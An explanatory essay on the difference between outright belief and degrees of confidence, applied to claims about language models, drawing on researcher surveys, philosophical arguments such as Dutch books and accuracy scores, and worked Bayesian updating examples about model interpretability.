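# Yes-or-no belief and degrees of confidence in claims about language models

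## What is claimed about language models, and what it is to believe it

A language model is a statistical model that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers tune on enormous amounts of text until the network's predictions come close to what people wrote. To answer a question, the model draws a word or piece of a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the step. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers.

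Nobody writes down the rules by which a large language model answers, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it does and why. They often disagree about what an experiment has shown. They also differ, less openly, in the form their opinions take. Suppose a researcher is told that a new model deceives its users more often than the last one. She may accept or reject the claim outright, hold it with some degree of confidence, or reply that it is too vague to believe or disbelieve and ask for a measured rate instead.

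### What it is to believe a claim

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which. Suppose a woman reaches a bus stop late at night and wonders whether the last bus has gone. She can believe that it has gone, believe that it is still to come, or suspend judgement, which means settling on neither. Yes-or-no belief consists of these three attitudes, with no degrees between them.

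She can also have a credence, a degree of confidence that the claim is true, written as a number from 0 to 1. If her credence that the bus has gone is 0.7, she thinks it has probably gone but would be only mildly surprised to see it arrive. These definitions don't determine which credence goes with which verdict. Of two people with a credence of 0.7, one may believe the bus has gone and start walking, while the other suspends judgement.

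It takes many evenings to show whether 0.7 was a good number, because on any one evening 0.7 leaves room for the bus to turn up. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims prove true. If she is well calibrated, the bus had already gone on about 70% of the nights when she said 0.7. Forecasters have formulas that turn such a record into a score. This check requires somebody to eventually learn whether the bus had gone, and for some claims about language models it is far from clear who or what could learn whether they are true.

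### Four kinds of claim

Some claims say how often a behaviour occurs. In a typical measurement from *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), researchers asked a model one multiple-choice question about belief in God 100 times, with four options running from never having believed to always having believed. They also asked it thirteen questions about the supernatural, such as whether ghosts exist, 100 times each. The results are counts, so a statement about how many of the 100 runs ended in "I believe in God now" is true or false whatever one thinks about machines and religion.

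Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe two settings that affect how often a model gives a particular response. The first is temperature, which the user chooses. At a low temperature the model almost always produces its most probable words, and raising it makes less probable words more likely to appear. The second is the sampling method, which can restrict the choice to a short list of the most probable words. A user can therefore make the same model look consistent or erratic without changing anything inside it, so a claim like "the model does this 30% of the time" is incomplete without the prompt and the settings.

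Other claims compare two methods. Keeling and Street cite a well-known one from 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues found that prompting a model to reason step by step before it answers, so that it writes out a chain of thought, substantially improves its performance on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. That is a claim about a difference between two scores, and it holds of particular models on particular tasks. (Whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer is a separate dispute, about what researchers call faithfulness.)

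A claim can also be about what a component inside the model does. In the *Proceedings of the 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), one team describes a tiny model with a single layer and only two attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in a text to another. The model's only task was to identify who receives something in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to...", and it did so perfectly. After taking apart the signals inside the model and altering some of its inputs, the team concluded that one head forms an additive subcircuit and the other a contrastive one, and that the two together solve the task. "Additive" and "contrastive" are interpretations of the measurements, so a critic could accept every number in the study and still doubt that these words describe what the heads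 do. There is more room for such doubt with a model that has thousands of heads and no single task.

The last kind of claim, which causes the most trouble, attributes a mental state to a model, such as understanding a sentence or being confident of an answer. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa said there was "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand, and the philosopher Cheryl Chen said that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. If Chen is right, no test score could establish that a chatbot understands. Millière (2026) surveys the wider dispute between those who credit language models with human-like capacities and those who see shallow pattern matching, and traces it to deep philosophical disagreements about what language and cognition are. More experiments will not end this dispute unless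 the two sides first agree on what results would settle it.

### Whether a model can be confident

A language model's confidence is a good test case because researchers report it as a precise number. Keeling and Street, of Google Research, ask whether these reports describe anything real.

They argue first that scientists mean such statements literally, so "the model is 75% confident" attributes a real degree of confidence to the model and is not just shorthand for a useful number that engineers extract from it. The developers of these measurements say that they want honest models, and they worry that a model might become calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a real degree of confidence, which the measured number could fail to match.

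Keeling and Street conclude that it is "at least plausible" that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive. The argument in favour is an inference to the best explanation. A model can navigate a simulated space by text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has internal degrees of confidence about where things are. But it may only have learned statistical patterns in how people write about space. Probes, small separate networks that researchers train to read a model's internal activity, provide better evidence. They can tell true statements from false ones better than chance, so that activity contains some information about truth. Keeling and Street reply that a signal that correlates with truth need not be a belief, since a desire whose strength happened to track the truth would produce the same signal, and that a belief-like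 state need not come in degrees.

Their third argument is about measurement, and it should bother even someone who is sure that models have credences. Researchers use three main techniques, which Keeling and Street illustrate with the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*:

- They ask the model how confident it is. The reply, however, comes out of a random draw, and another draw might give another number.
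- They ask the question 100 times and count. If "David Fincher" comes back 95 times, they infer a confidence of about 95%. Keeling and Street think this might work at a temperature of 1 with no restriction on the draw, since those settings match the probabilities that the model learned in training, but they know of no mechanism that would make the count reveal a credence.
- They read off the probability that the model gives to the word "Yes". But "sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, "probably" means something in between, and rewording the question shifts all the probabilities.

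A deeper difficulty with the third technique is that its probabilities are for words, whereas a credence is a degree of confidence in a claim. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), which relies on word probabilities, includes a similar warning about its own references to what models "believe".

A more recent result gives the idea more support. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and test whether an observer can use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They find that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that the predictions broadly improve as models become more capable. Inference to the best explanation relies on successful prediction, so this result ought to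 raise one's credence that models have credences. It is less clear by how much, because Keeling and Street asked about a state inside the model that causes its behaviour, and a description can predict behaviour well without identifying its cause.

### Three things "70%" can mean

The *Fight Club* example also shows how easily one percentage passes for another. A figure of 70% in a discussion of language models may be any of the following:

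- a credence: a researcher is 0.7 confident that the new model misleads users more often than the old one;
- a frequency: the model misled the user in 70 of 100 runs;
- a score: the model answered 70 of 100 test questions correctly.

Frequencies, scores and credences vary independently. A researcher who has watched thousands of runs can be almost certain, with a credence of 0.99, that the model misleads users in 65 to 75% of them. Two models can get the same score even though one is much less sure of its answers, a complaint about current tests that Keeling and Street quote from the evaluation literature. The 95 answers of "David Fincher" give a frequency. They also give a score if one counts right answers, since Fincher did direct the film, but they give a credence only if the counting technique works. That credence would be the model's. The researcher's confidence that the model has this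 credence is a separate number, and it should be much lower if Keeling and Street are right.

### How divided researchers were in 2022

The best-known record of disagreement over such claims is the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The survey was aimed at researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models came out of, who had at least two recent publications at its main venues. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 met that criterion, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 73% of respondents worked in academia.

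Respondents read a series of statements and chose between agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree and disagree. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option to push people to take a side, and anyone with even a slight leaning was to pick a "weakly" answer. Those who could not judge could call the question ill-posed, call themselves insufficiently informed, or prefer not to say. The format was therefore close to yes-or-no belief, with the option to suspend judgement. The "weakly" answers allowed for some difference of degree, but "weakly agree" could mean either low confidence or agreement with reservations, and the headline figures merge it with full agreement.

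Of those surveyed, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Agreeing did not require believing that any model of 2022 understood language. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought the field should. Only 3 to 5% called any of the questions on understanding ill-posed, although many commented that they would have liked a definition. Agreement with the statement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. It rose to 67% overall for models that also learn from images and other data.

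The 51% is a share of people, and possibly nobody in the survey held a credence near 0.51. The figure would be the same whether respondents were certain of their answers or only leaned slightly towards them.

In an unusual second round of questions, the survey asked respondents to predict what percentage of the group would agree with each statement, choosing among five bands of 20 percentage points. The true percentages came from the survey itself, so these predictions, unlike opinions on understanding, had a known right answer.

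| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing methods can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and model accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| Some text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% |

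The error about scaling was the largest in the survey, and only 11% of respondents foresaw the level of support for neighbouring sciences. Michael and colleagues suggest that loud voices, on social media for instance, distort the field's view of its own opinions. They also mention that people who are unsure may guess near the middle. The table fits this second explanation fairly well, since every large error is towards 50%. The same explanation casts some doubt on how Michael and colleagues read the accurate prediction about understanding. They take it as a sign that the field knows the question is controversial, but guesses that drift towards 50% will look well informed whenever the true figure is near 50%.

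Respondents also rated their confidence in their predictions. Those who called themselves completely confident did worst, missing by 20.9 percentage points on average, and those who were slightly confident did best, missing by 18.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, and about 16 people, or 5% of the sample, were completely confident.

### Later surveys

For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected 303 complete survey responses from researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. About 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent. From a list of abilities, 36% ticked understanding as one that current systems lack, and Højer and colleagues take this as a change from the even split of 2022.

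That reading is shaky, because the earlier statement concerned a possible model and the later question concerned existing ones. Leaving a box unticked is also weak evidence that a respondent believes the ability is present. In the same list, 47% of respondents did not tick embodiment, meaning a place in the physical world, though a chatbot plainly lacks it. Some respondents rejected the format altogether. One wrote that they could not answer yes or no because intelligence is a matter of degree along several dimensions, with no threshold between "intelligent" and "unintelligent".

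Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked for probabilities instead. They surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Among those asked how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, the median answer was 1% and the mean about 12%, so a minority gave far higher figures than the rest. Yes-or-no answers would probably have shown only a large majority for no.

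O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise surveys that ask researchers for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, which analyses 4,260 responses to a mid-2024 survey, they argue that such surveys treat researchers as having privileged access to the future and hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. This is a reason not to quote a median alone, but it is a weaker objection to the method itself, since Dreksler and colleagues published the spread of answers and also asked people how confident they were in their own forecasts. The median confidence among the researchers surveyed was 51%, which meant "somewhat confident" on the scale provided.

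## The case for yes-or-no belief

In *Intention as a Model for Belief* (2014), the philosopher Richard Holton argues that people's natural state of mind is outright belief, another name for yes-or-no belief. He also argues that nothing in the mind matches credences, or degrees of confidence, as philosophers usually describe them. If he is right, researchers who are asked for probabilities in surveys may not have degrees of confidence to report.

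Holton draws part of his evidence from a problem about breast cancer screening. Researchers told experienced physicians how common the disease is and how often the test comes back positive for women with and without it, then asked how likely a woman with a positive result is to have it. Fewer than one in ten physicians answered correctly when the figures were probabilities, but about half did when the figures were counts of women. Holton argues that if physicians held probabilities as degrees of belief, the probability version should have been easier, because it gives those degrees directly. He concludes that people treat probabilities like any other arithmetic, through outright beliefs such as "there is a one in ten chance that she is ill".

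The experiment shows that people calculate badly with stated probabilities, but they could still have degrees of confidence, since someone can be surer of one thing than another without knowing any formula. Carruthers, in *Belief and Knowledge*, agrees with Holton that likelihood is part of what a person believes, not how strongly they believe it. But he also points to extensive evidence that almost every animal studied represents likelihoods as rough magnitudes. If he is right, something that plays much of the role of a credence guides thought even when no one is calculating.

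Unlike Holton, most defenders of yes-or-no belief accept that people have credences, but they argue that people need such beliefs as well. Staffel, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, traces the challenge they face to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who asked in 1970 what purpose belief still served once people had credences.

### Minds that have to simplify

The most popular argument for yes-or-no belief is that reasoning with credences alone is too much work. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model deceives its users more often than the last one. The team makes 12 assumptions, including that its transcripts are complete, that its graders recognise deception, and that both models ran at the same temperature. Each assumption is true or false, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and the right conclusion might be different for any of them. If the team treats ten of the assumptions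 as settled, only 2² = 4 combinations remain.

| Assumptions left open | Combinations to weigh | Chance that all the settled ones are true |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | (none settled) |
| 6 | 64 | 94% |
| 2 | 4 | 90% |
| 0 | 1 | 89% |

The last column gives the chance that at least one settled assumption is false, if the team has a credence of 0.99 in each and the assumptions are independent. With ten settled assumptions, that chance is about 10%. The preface paradox also arises from this difference between confidence in each claim and confidence in all of them together. At a credence of 0.95 in each of the ten, the chance of a mistake would be 40%. So the method works well only if the team is selective about what it settles.

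The team could need as many as 4,095 separate numbers to fix the probability of every combination of 12 assumptions. Twelve credences would be enough if the assumptions were independent, but real assumptions rarely are. For example, graders who miss subtle deceptions will probably miss more of them in incomplete transcripts.

Staffel gives a smaller example, in which someone wants to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match but can't remember where the match is. Her credences are 0.48 for New York, 0.48 for Boston and 0.04 for Los Angeles, and she puts the chance of rain in the three cities at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. The full calculation is 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772. If she takes it for granted that the match is in New York or Boston, she only has to average 0.7 and 0.9, which gives 0.8. Her outright belief limits the possibilities that her credences have to cover,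 but she still uses credences for the possibilities that remain.

Staffel herself raises a problem with this shortcut. Once the reasoner rules out Los Angeles, the remaining credences no longer add up to 1, so the reasoner has to scale each one up from 0.48 to 0.5. Staffel calls this step pseudo-conditionalization, because it follows the rule by which an ideal reasoner would update on new evidence, although no evidence has come in. The step is trivial with two cities, but with hundreds of connected claims it belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is always fast, so a shortcut that requires it would save little computation. Kinney, in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, agrees that pseudo-conditionalization is as intractable as exact updating.

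Staffel proposes that people don't perform it. They use methods that take less effort, so their beliefs and credences are sometimes inconsistent, both at a single time and across contexts. This preserves the simplification argument, but it means that anyone who relies on outright beliefs should expect some inconsistency.

### Belief as a disposition

A reasoner who simplifies also needs a way to know what to leave out. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe a man called Renzo who has to return a DVD before the shop closes in twenty minutes. An express train costs $3 and gets him there on time. Another train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of not stopping at the right street, in which case he will also pay a $5 fine. Its average cost is therefore $4.50, so he takes the express.

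Renzo has ignored many possibilities, including that the station scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy a second one. If he gives this a probability of 0.0001, he has eight outcomes to consider instead of four, and the average costs become $4.5002 and $3.0003. The extra work makes no difference to his choice. He also could not first calculate which possibilities are safe to ignore, because he would have to consider them all to do that.

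Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must have automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain claims as true, and that believing a claim consists at least partly in having such a disposition. They define treating a claim as true as evaluating one's options by the same procedure one would use if supposing it true. Belief therefore differs from high credence. A man could have a credence of 0.9999 that his ticket will work and still not treat that claim as true, because he always allows for the faulty scanner.

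The disposition has to give way when a mistake would have serious consequences. In another of Ross and Schroeder's examples, Sarah has heard that the sandwich on the right of the fridge is almond butter and the one on the left is peanut butter, and she can't tell them apart by looking. She gives the one on the right to a friend who has no allergies, but she would give tuna to her nephew, whom peanuts could kill. Her evidence is the same in both cases. On their account, she can still believe that the sandwich on the right is almond butter when her nephew visits, but the danger to him stops her from relying on that belief in her reasoning.

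Defenders of yes-or-no belief also argue that only belief explains what it is to be wrong. Someone who believed a claim that turns out to be false was wrong about it, but someone who had a credence of 0.99 in it can protest that she took no stand, since she allowed for the other outcome. This argument has some force in disputes about language models, where it is hard to show that a researcher who reports only credences was wrong about a single claim.

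### Full belief and serious possibility

Isaac Levi gave yes-or-no belief a more basic role than saving effort. In *Belief, Doubt, and Evidentialism*, Levi (2012) uses the American purchase of Alaska as an example. He is sure that it happened within a year or so of 1867, and fairly confident that it happened in 1867 itself. His full belief rules out years such as 1850 and 1890, and his degrees of confidence apply to the few years left open.

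On this view, credences depend on full beliefs, because a person has to rule out some possibilities before she can distribute confidence over the rest. A researcher who is 0.7 confident that the new model deceives users more often than the old one assigns no confidence to the possibility that neither model exists. She rules that out because she fully believes that both exist. Levi calls full belief a person's "standard for serious possibility".

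Full belief in Levi's sense is a stronger attitude than the one Staffel describes. Her tennis fan knows that the match might be in Los Angeles but neglects the chance because it is small, whereas someone who fully believes a claim sees no chance that it is false. Hansson explains that Levi counts such a belief as infallible, meaning that the believer gives it maximum certainty, but not as incorrigible, or immune to revision. Levi accepts that he may later have good reason to stop believing what he is now certain of.

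Levi (2016), in *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible*, amends William James's advice to seek truth and avoid error. He says inquirers should seek information and avoid error. A researcher who suspends judgement on everything makes no errors, but she also answers none of her questions, so at some point the information is worth the risk of being certain and wrong.

### Assertion and shared work

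In *Belief*, MacFarlane (2023) thinks that credences can explain how a person acts, and that the point of belief is instead to coordinate with others.

Scientific papers are a good example of what he may have in mind. Authors assert their results, and later authors build on them without passing on a probability. When Keeling and Street cite the 2022 result that step-by-step prompting improves a model's performance, they report it as a finding. Suppose authors gave a credence for each result instead. A study that depended on five earlier results, each with a credence of 0.9, would begin from a joint credence of 0.59 if the results were independent. If two of the results came from the same dataset, the researchers couldn't calculate the joint credence without knowing how errors in the two were connected. When authors simply assert their results, later authors don't have to make these calculations,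 and it is clear who was wrong if a result fails.

But the doubt remains even when nobody writes it down, and a result that rests on several earlier papers may be much less secure than any one of them suggests. People tend to lose track of such doubt. Holton cites experiments in which participants read that an animal in a story was probably a dog and then judged how likely it was to chew slippers. Although these participants remembered that the information was only probable, their answers did not differ significantly from those of participants who read that the animal was a dog. These experiments are good evidence that people think as Holton describes, but they do little to show that people should think that way.

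The argument from assertion also applies more to publications than to minds. An author can assert a result in print while privately giving it a credence of 0.8, and her readers can form their own credences. The argument therefore supplements the argument from simplification without replacing it. This fits the suggestion in *Settling the Unsettled* that outright belief may have several roles at once.

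### Whether people draw the distinction

Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) tested whether people recognise two kinds of belief. They showed participants short stories in which a character came to believe something, for instance that another person was innocent of a crime. In some versions the character believed it because of the evidence, and in others out of loyalty. Participants were significantly more likely to describe the belief as probabilistic when it came from evidence.

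In the first study of *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief*, Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo asked 279 undergraduates whether they agreed or disagreed with 20 claims, five each from politics, religion, morality and science. For each resulting belief, the students chose between saying that they believed it to be true as opposed to false and saying that they believed it to be true with some probability. They then rated how likely each belief was to be true, from 0 to 100%. The instructions explained that a person can be extremely confident of something and still find a percentage the natural way to express it, or be less confident and find a percentage odd.

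On average, the students called 8.7 of their 20 beliefs probabilistic, significantly fewer than the 10 expected if they had favored neither description. Those who were more confident overall chose the probabilistic description less often (a correlation of −0.47). But at equal levels of confidence, students were more likely to call a belief probabilistic if it was about science than if it was about politics, religion or morality, and more likely to call it yes-or-no if they thought it was morally good to hold.

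Nelson and colleagues expected intellectually humble people, those who recognise that they may be wrong, to prefer probabilities, but none of their four measures of humility as a personality trait showed this. They then ran two studies on samples representative of the United States, with 269 people judging political claims and 270 judging moral ones, and measured how humble each person was about each claim. One standard deviation more humility about a claim was associated with roughly double the odds of a probabilistic description in politics and about 2.5 times the odds in morality, again at equal levels of confidence.

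These results are good evidence that the distinction means something to people, because arbitrary choices would not vary so regularly with subject and humility. They are weaker evidence for the philosophers' case. Participants had to pick one of two descriptions that the researchers supplied, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that these choices may reflect how comfortable participants are with numbers. The studies also concern how people describe their beliefs, whereas Ross and Schroeder's claim is about how people reason with them. Participants found probabilities most natural for scientific claims, which may be the most relevant finding for researchers who study language models, though defenders of yes-or-no belief may not welcome it.

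### Evidence that falls short of belief

Suppose three independent experiments test the claim that a certain component of a model detects names, and each result is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 2). A person who begins with a credence of 0.5 should move to 0.67, then 0.80, then 0.89. A person with only yes-or-no attitudes may find that no single experiment is enough for belief, and suspend judgement each time. If suspending judgement means keeping no record of the evidence, the first two results will not affect how that person judges the claim after the third.

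Defenders reply that suspending judgement is itself an attitude. Someone who has never thought about the last bus has no attitude to whether it has gone, but the woman at the bus stop who suspends judgement treats the question as open. She relies on neither answer and has a reason to keep looking. In *Knowledge and Inquiry*, Olsson describes a model of this kind that Levi took from the philosopher Charles Peirce. In this model, belief settles a matter, and doubt is an uncomfortable state that people try to escape by inquiring. A person in doubt can also hold outright beliefs about the evidence, for example that two experiments so far have favoured the claim.

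Holton adds that doubt changes how people act. He imagines someone who believes that Brutus is honourable and then hears a series of rumours against him. The person stops confiding in Brutus so freely, but doesn't denounce him. In Holton's terms, the person now treats it as a live possibility that Brutus is honourable and also that he isn't, and prepares for both.

This is a fair answer to the charge that the evidence disappears, but it doesn't explain how evidence accumulates. Holton says that a person with two live possibilities need not consider either more probable. Then she has no way to register that the third experiment brought her closer to an answer than the second did. This is a serious problem for Holton, who does without credences. Staffel, and Ross and Schroeder, can say that her credence rose from 0.5 to 0.89 while she was still suspending judgement.

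### Reopening a settled claim

The opposite worry is that beliefs, once formed, are too hard to dislodge. Under the standard rule for updating credences, a possibility with a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence, so someone who has ruled a possibility out can't use that rule to reconsider it. She may also see no point in looking for more evidence. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American leaders presumably regarded it as settled that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, so they would have expected further inspections only to confirm what they already believed.

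Holton accepts some of this. A belief that people reconsidered at every new piece of evidence would save them no effort, so he thinks that reopening a question should take stronger evidence than it took to influence the original answer, and that people should ignore anything weaker. Someone who has chosen a restaurant after reading the reviews needn't reconsider because of one more review, but would need to after a fire in the kitchen. In the model that Olsson describes, belief also usually turns back into doubt because of a surprise. Neither answer covers contrary evidence that arrives in small, unsurprising pieces, as it often does in a field where a result weakens through a series of partial replications.

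A better reply is that a claim can be settled for one purpose and open for another. In an example of Staffel's, someone believes that the bus will get her to a friend's house at 6 pm, then learns that it would be very bad to be late, and starts to allow for delays. A research team can likewise treat its graders as reliable when choosing which prompts to run next, but check them before publishing the claim that a model is deceptive. This reply is harder for Levi to give, because on his account a believer sees no chance of error and so has no reason to check, however much is at stake. Ross and Schroeder can give it easily, but on their account a belief gives way only when the person has in mind how bad a mistake would be, as when Sarah gives her nephew the tuna sandwich because she knows about his allergy.

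## The case for degrees of confidence

Anyone who treats a claim as settled needs a rule for when to reconsider it. People who hold only credences, or degrees of confidence, don't need one, because they never treat a claim as settled and even weak evidence changes how confident they are. On this view, rational opinion consists of credences that obey the rules of probability. Philosophers call the requirement to obey those rules probabilism, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes it as not especially controversial by the standards of philosophy.

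Credences must follow three rules. No credence is below 0. A claim that is bound to be true, such as "the model either deceives its users or doesn't", gets a credence of 1. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate credences. So a person's credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1.

### The betting argument

The older argument for these rules, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, uses bets. It treats a person's credence in a claim as the price in dollars at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. She would buy a ticket on each for a total of $1.02. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses two cents whatever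 happens. If her credences add up to less than 1, she loses by selling. At 0.6 and 0.2, she would sell the two tickets for 80 cents and then owe $1, a loss of 20 cents.

Anyone whose credences break the rules is open to some set of bets like this, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, gives two reasons why the argument fails to convince people. Some deny that a rational person always maximises her expected gains. The more serious problem is that a sure loss shows only that her credences are bad for her finances, which doesn't obviously make them a bad picture of the world. The philosopher Brian Skyrms replied that the loss is just a vivid sign of a deeper inconsistency, since she values the same prospect differently depending on how someone describes it. Joyce accepts this but points out that the inconsistency is in how she values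 things, so the argument still doesn't show that anything is wrong with her beliefs.

### The accuracy argument

Joyce's own argument leaves money out. It begins from the difference between a guess and an estimate. Someone who guesses that a baseball player will get two hits in his next ten at-bats is just as wrong if he gets three as if he gets ten. With an estimate, closeness counts, and 3.27 hits can be a good estimate although nobody can get 3.27 hits. Joyce holds that outright beliefs, like guesses, are simply right or wrong, whereas a credence is an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. (The AI researcher Richard Ngo would object here that truth itself comes in degrees.)

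The next step is to measure how far credences are from the truth. One measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between each credence and the truth value, so lower is better. Joyce applies it to someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation:

| Credences in the claim and its negation | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false |
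|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The second pair is more accurate whether or not the claim is true, so she can see that she should not stay with the first. If each pair of credences is a point on a graph, the pairs that add up to 1 form a straight line between (1, 0), which is exactly right if the claim is true, and (0, 1), which is exactly right if it is false. For any point off the line, the nearest point on the line is closer to both ends.

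The last step is to show that this doesn't depend on the Brier score. Joyce lists conditions that he thinks any reasonable measure of inaccuracy must meet. He proves that, under any such measure, if credences break the rules, some other set of credences is more accurate in every possible case. Maher objects in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of the conditions are implausible and that the proof fails without them. This objection has less force against later proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes one that assumes only that the score changes smoothly with the credences and that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a person whose credences obey the rules expects those credences to score best. It also proves the converse, that if credences obey the rules, no other set is more accurate in every possible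 case.

Even so, the argument may not tell a person how to repair her credences. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Her credence is 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. The natural repair is to lower her credence in tails to 0.3, but if the coin lands tails, this worsens her Brier score from 0.325 to 0.49. Every pair of credences that is certain to score better than hers changes her credence in heads, the one her evidence supported. The argument gives strong grounds for thinking that credences should fit together, but they should also fit the evidence.

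### One claim, two experiments

A rule determines how credences change with evidence. A language model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose a researcher starts with a credence of 0.30 that a model uses a certain direction in this space to track whether a statement is true.

She first tries an intervention, pushing the activity along the direction to see whether the model's verdicts flip. She thinks they have a 0.8 chance of flipping if the claim is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false, because a hard push might flip them for some other reason. The verdicts flip. Given her original credence of 0.30, the probability that the claim was true and the verdicts would flip was 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24. The probability that it was false and they would flip was 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14. Her new credence is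 the first probability divided by the sum of both, 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. This is Bayesian updating, or conditionalization. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that if a person knows in advance which results are possible, planning to update in this way maximises her expected accuracy.

The calculation is easier in odds. A credence of 0.30 is odds of 3 to 7, and the likelihood ratio of the result is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Multiplying them gives odds of 12 to 7, or a credence of 0.63 again. She then runs a transfer test to see whether a direction found in one kind of text also works in another, and the direction fails the test. She had put the chance of failure at 0.3 if the claim was true and 0.7 if it was false, a likelihood ratio of 3/7.

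| Stage | Odds | Credence | Verdict if belief takes 0.9 | Verdict if belief takes 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 : 7 | 0.30 | suspend | disbelieve |
| Intervention succeeds (× 4) | 12 : 7 | 0.63 | suspend | believe |
| Transfer test fails (× 3/7) | 36 : 49 | 0.42 | suspend | suspend |

The last two columns show what a yes-or-no record would have contained. With a strict standard for belief, the researcher suspends judgement three times, so the record doesn't show that her confidence changed. With a lax standard, she goes from disbelief to belief and then to neither, so the record shows the direction of each change but makes her look erratic.

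She could also write down outright beliefs about the evidence, as defenders of yes-or-no belief recommend: one test succeeded and one failed. Although the count is even, the two results together favour the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 4 × 3/7 = 12/7, so she ends up more confident than she began. The order of the tests doesn't affect the 0.42, but it can make a difference under Holton's advice to ignore weak evidence against what one has already settled, because the first result may settle the matter before the second arrives.

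### Evidence that is itself uncertain

The calculation above treats the failure of the transfer test as certain. The philosopher C. I. Lewis thought that nothing could be probable unless something else were certain. Richard Jeffrey disagreed. He held that probabilities can rest on other probabilities, and that no empirical claim need ever have a credence of 1.

Suppose the direction has a small effect on the second kind of text, and the researcher is only 0.9 confident that this counts as a failure. Her credence in the claim would be 0.42 if the test failed and 0.80 if it passed. Jeffrey's rule is to average the two, weighted by how confident she is of each result: 0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.46. If a colleague later convinces her that the effect was real, she can revise the 0.9 and calculate again. If she had given the failure a credence of 1, the standard rule could never have lowered it.

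The rule doesn't supply the weight of 0.9, which she has to judge from the results. But it does answer part of Levi's argument that a person must fully believe some things before she can be confident of others. She can be 0.999 confident that the software ran correctly and include that small doubt in the calculation. Jeffrey took the same view of science as a whole, replying to the philosopher Richard Rudner that scientists can assign probabilities to hypotheses without accepting or rejecting them.

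### Where the starting credence comes from

The most common objection to this approach concerns the starting confidence of 0.30. After the same two tests, a sceptical colleague who began at 0.10 would be at 0.16, and an enthusiast who began at 0.60 would be at 0.72, even though all three followed the rules of probability.

One proposal is to begin with equal credence in every possibility. Richard Pettigrew derives this principle of indifference from the advice to make one's worst possible score as good as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such caution is extreme. It would also make someone prefer a certain £2 to a gamble that pays either £1 or £1,000,000. It also isn't obvious how to divide up the possibilities. A researcher who considers only whether or not the model uses the direction should begin at 0.5, but if she considers whether it uses this direction, a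 different one, or no single direction, she should begin at 0.33.

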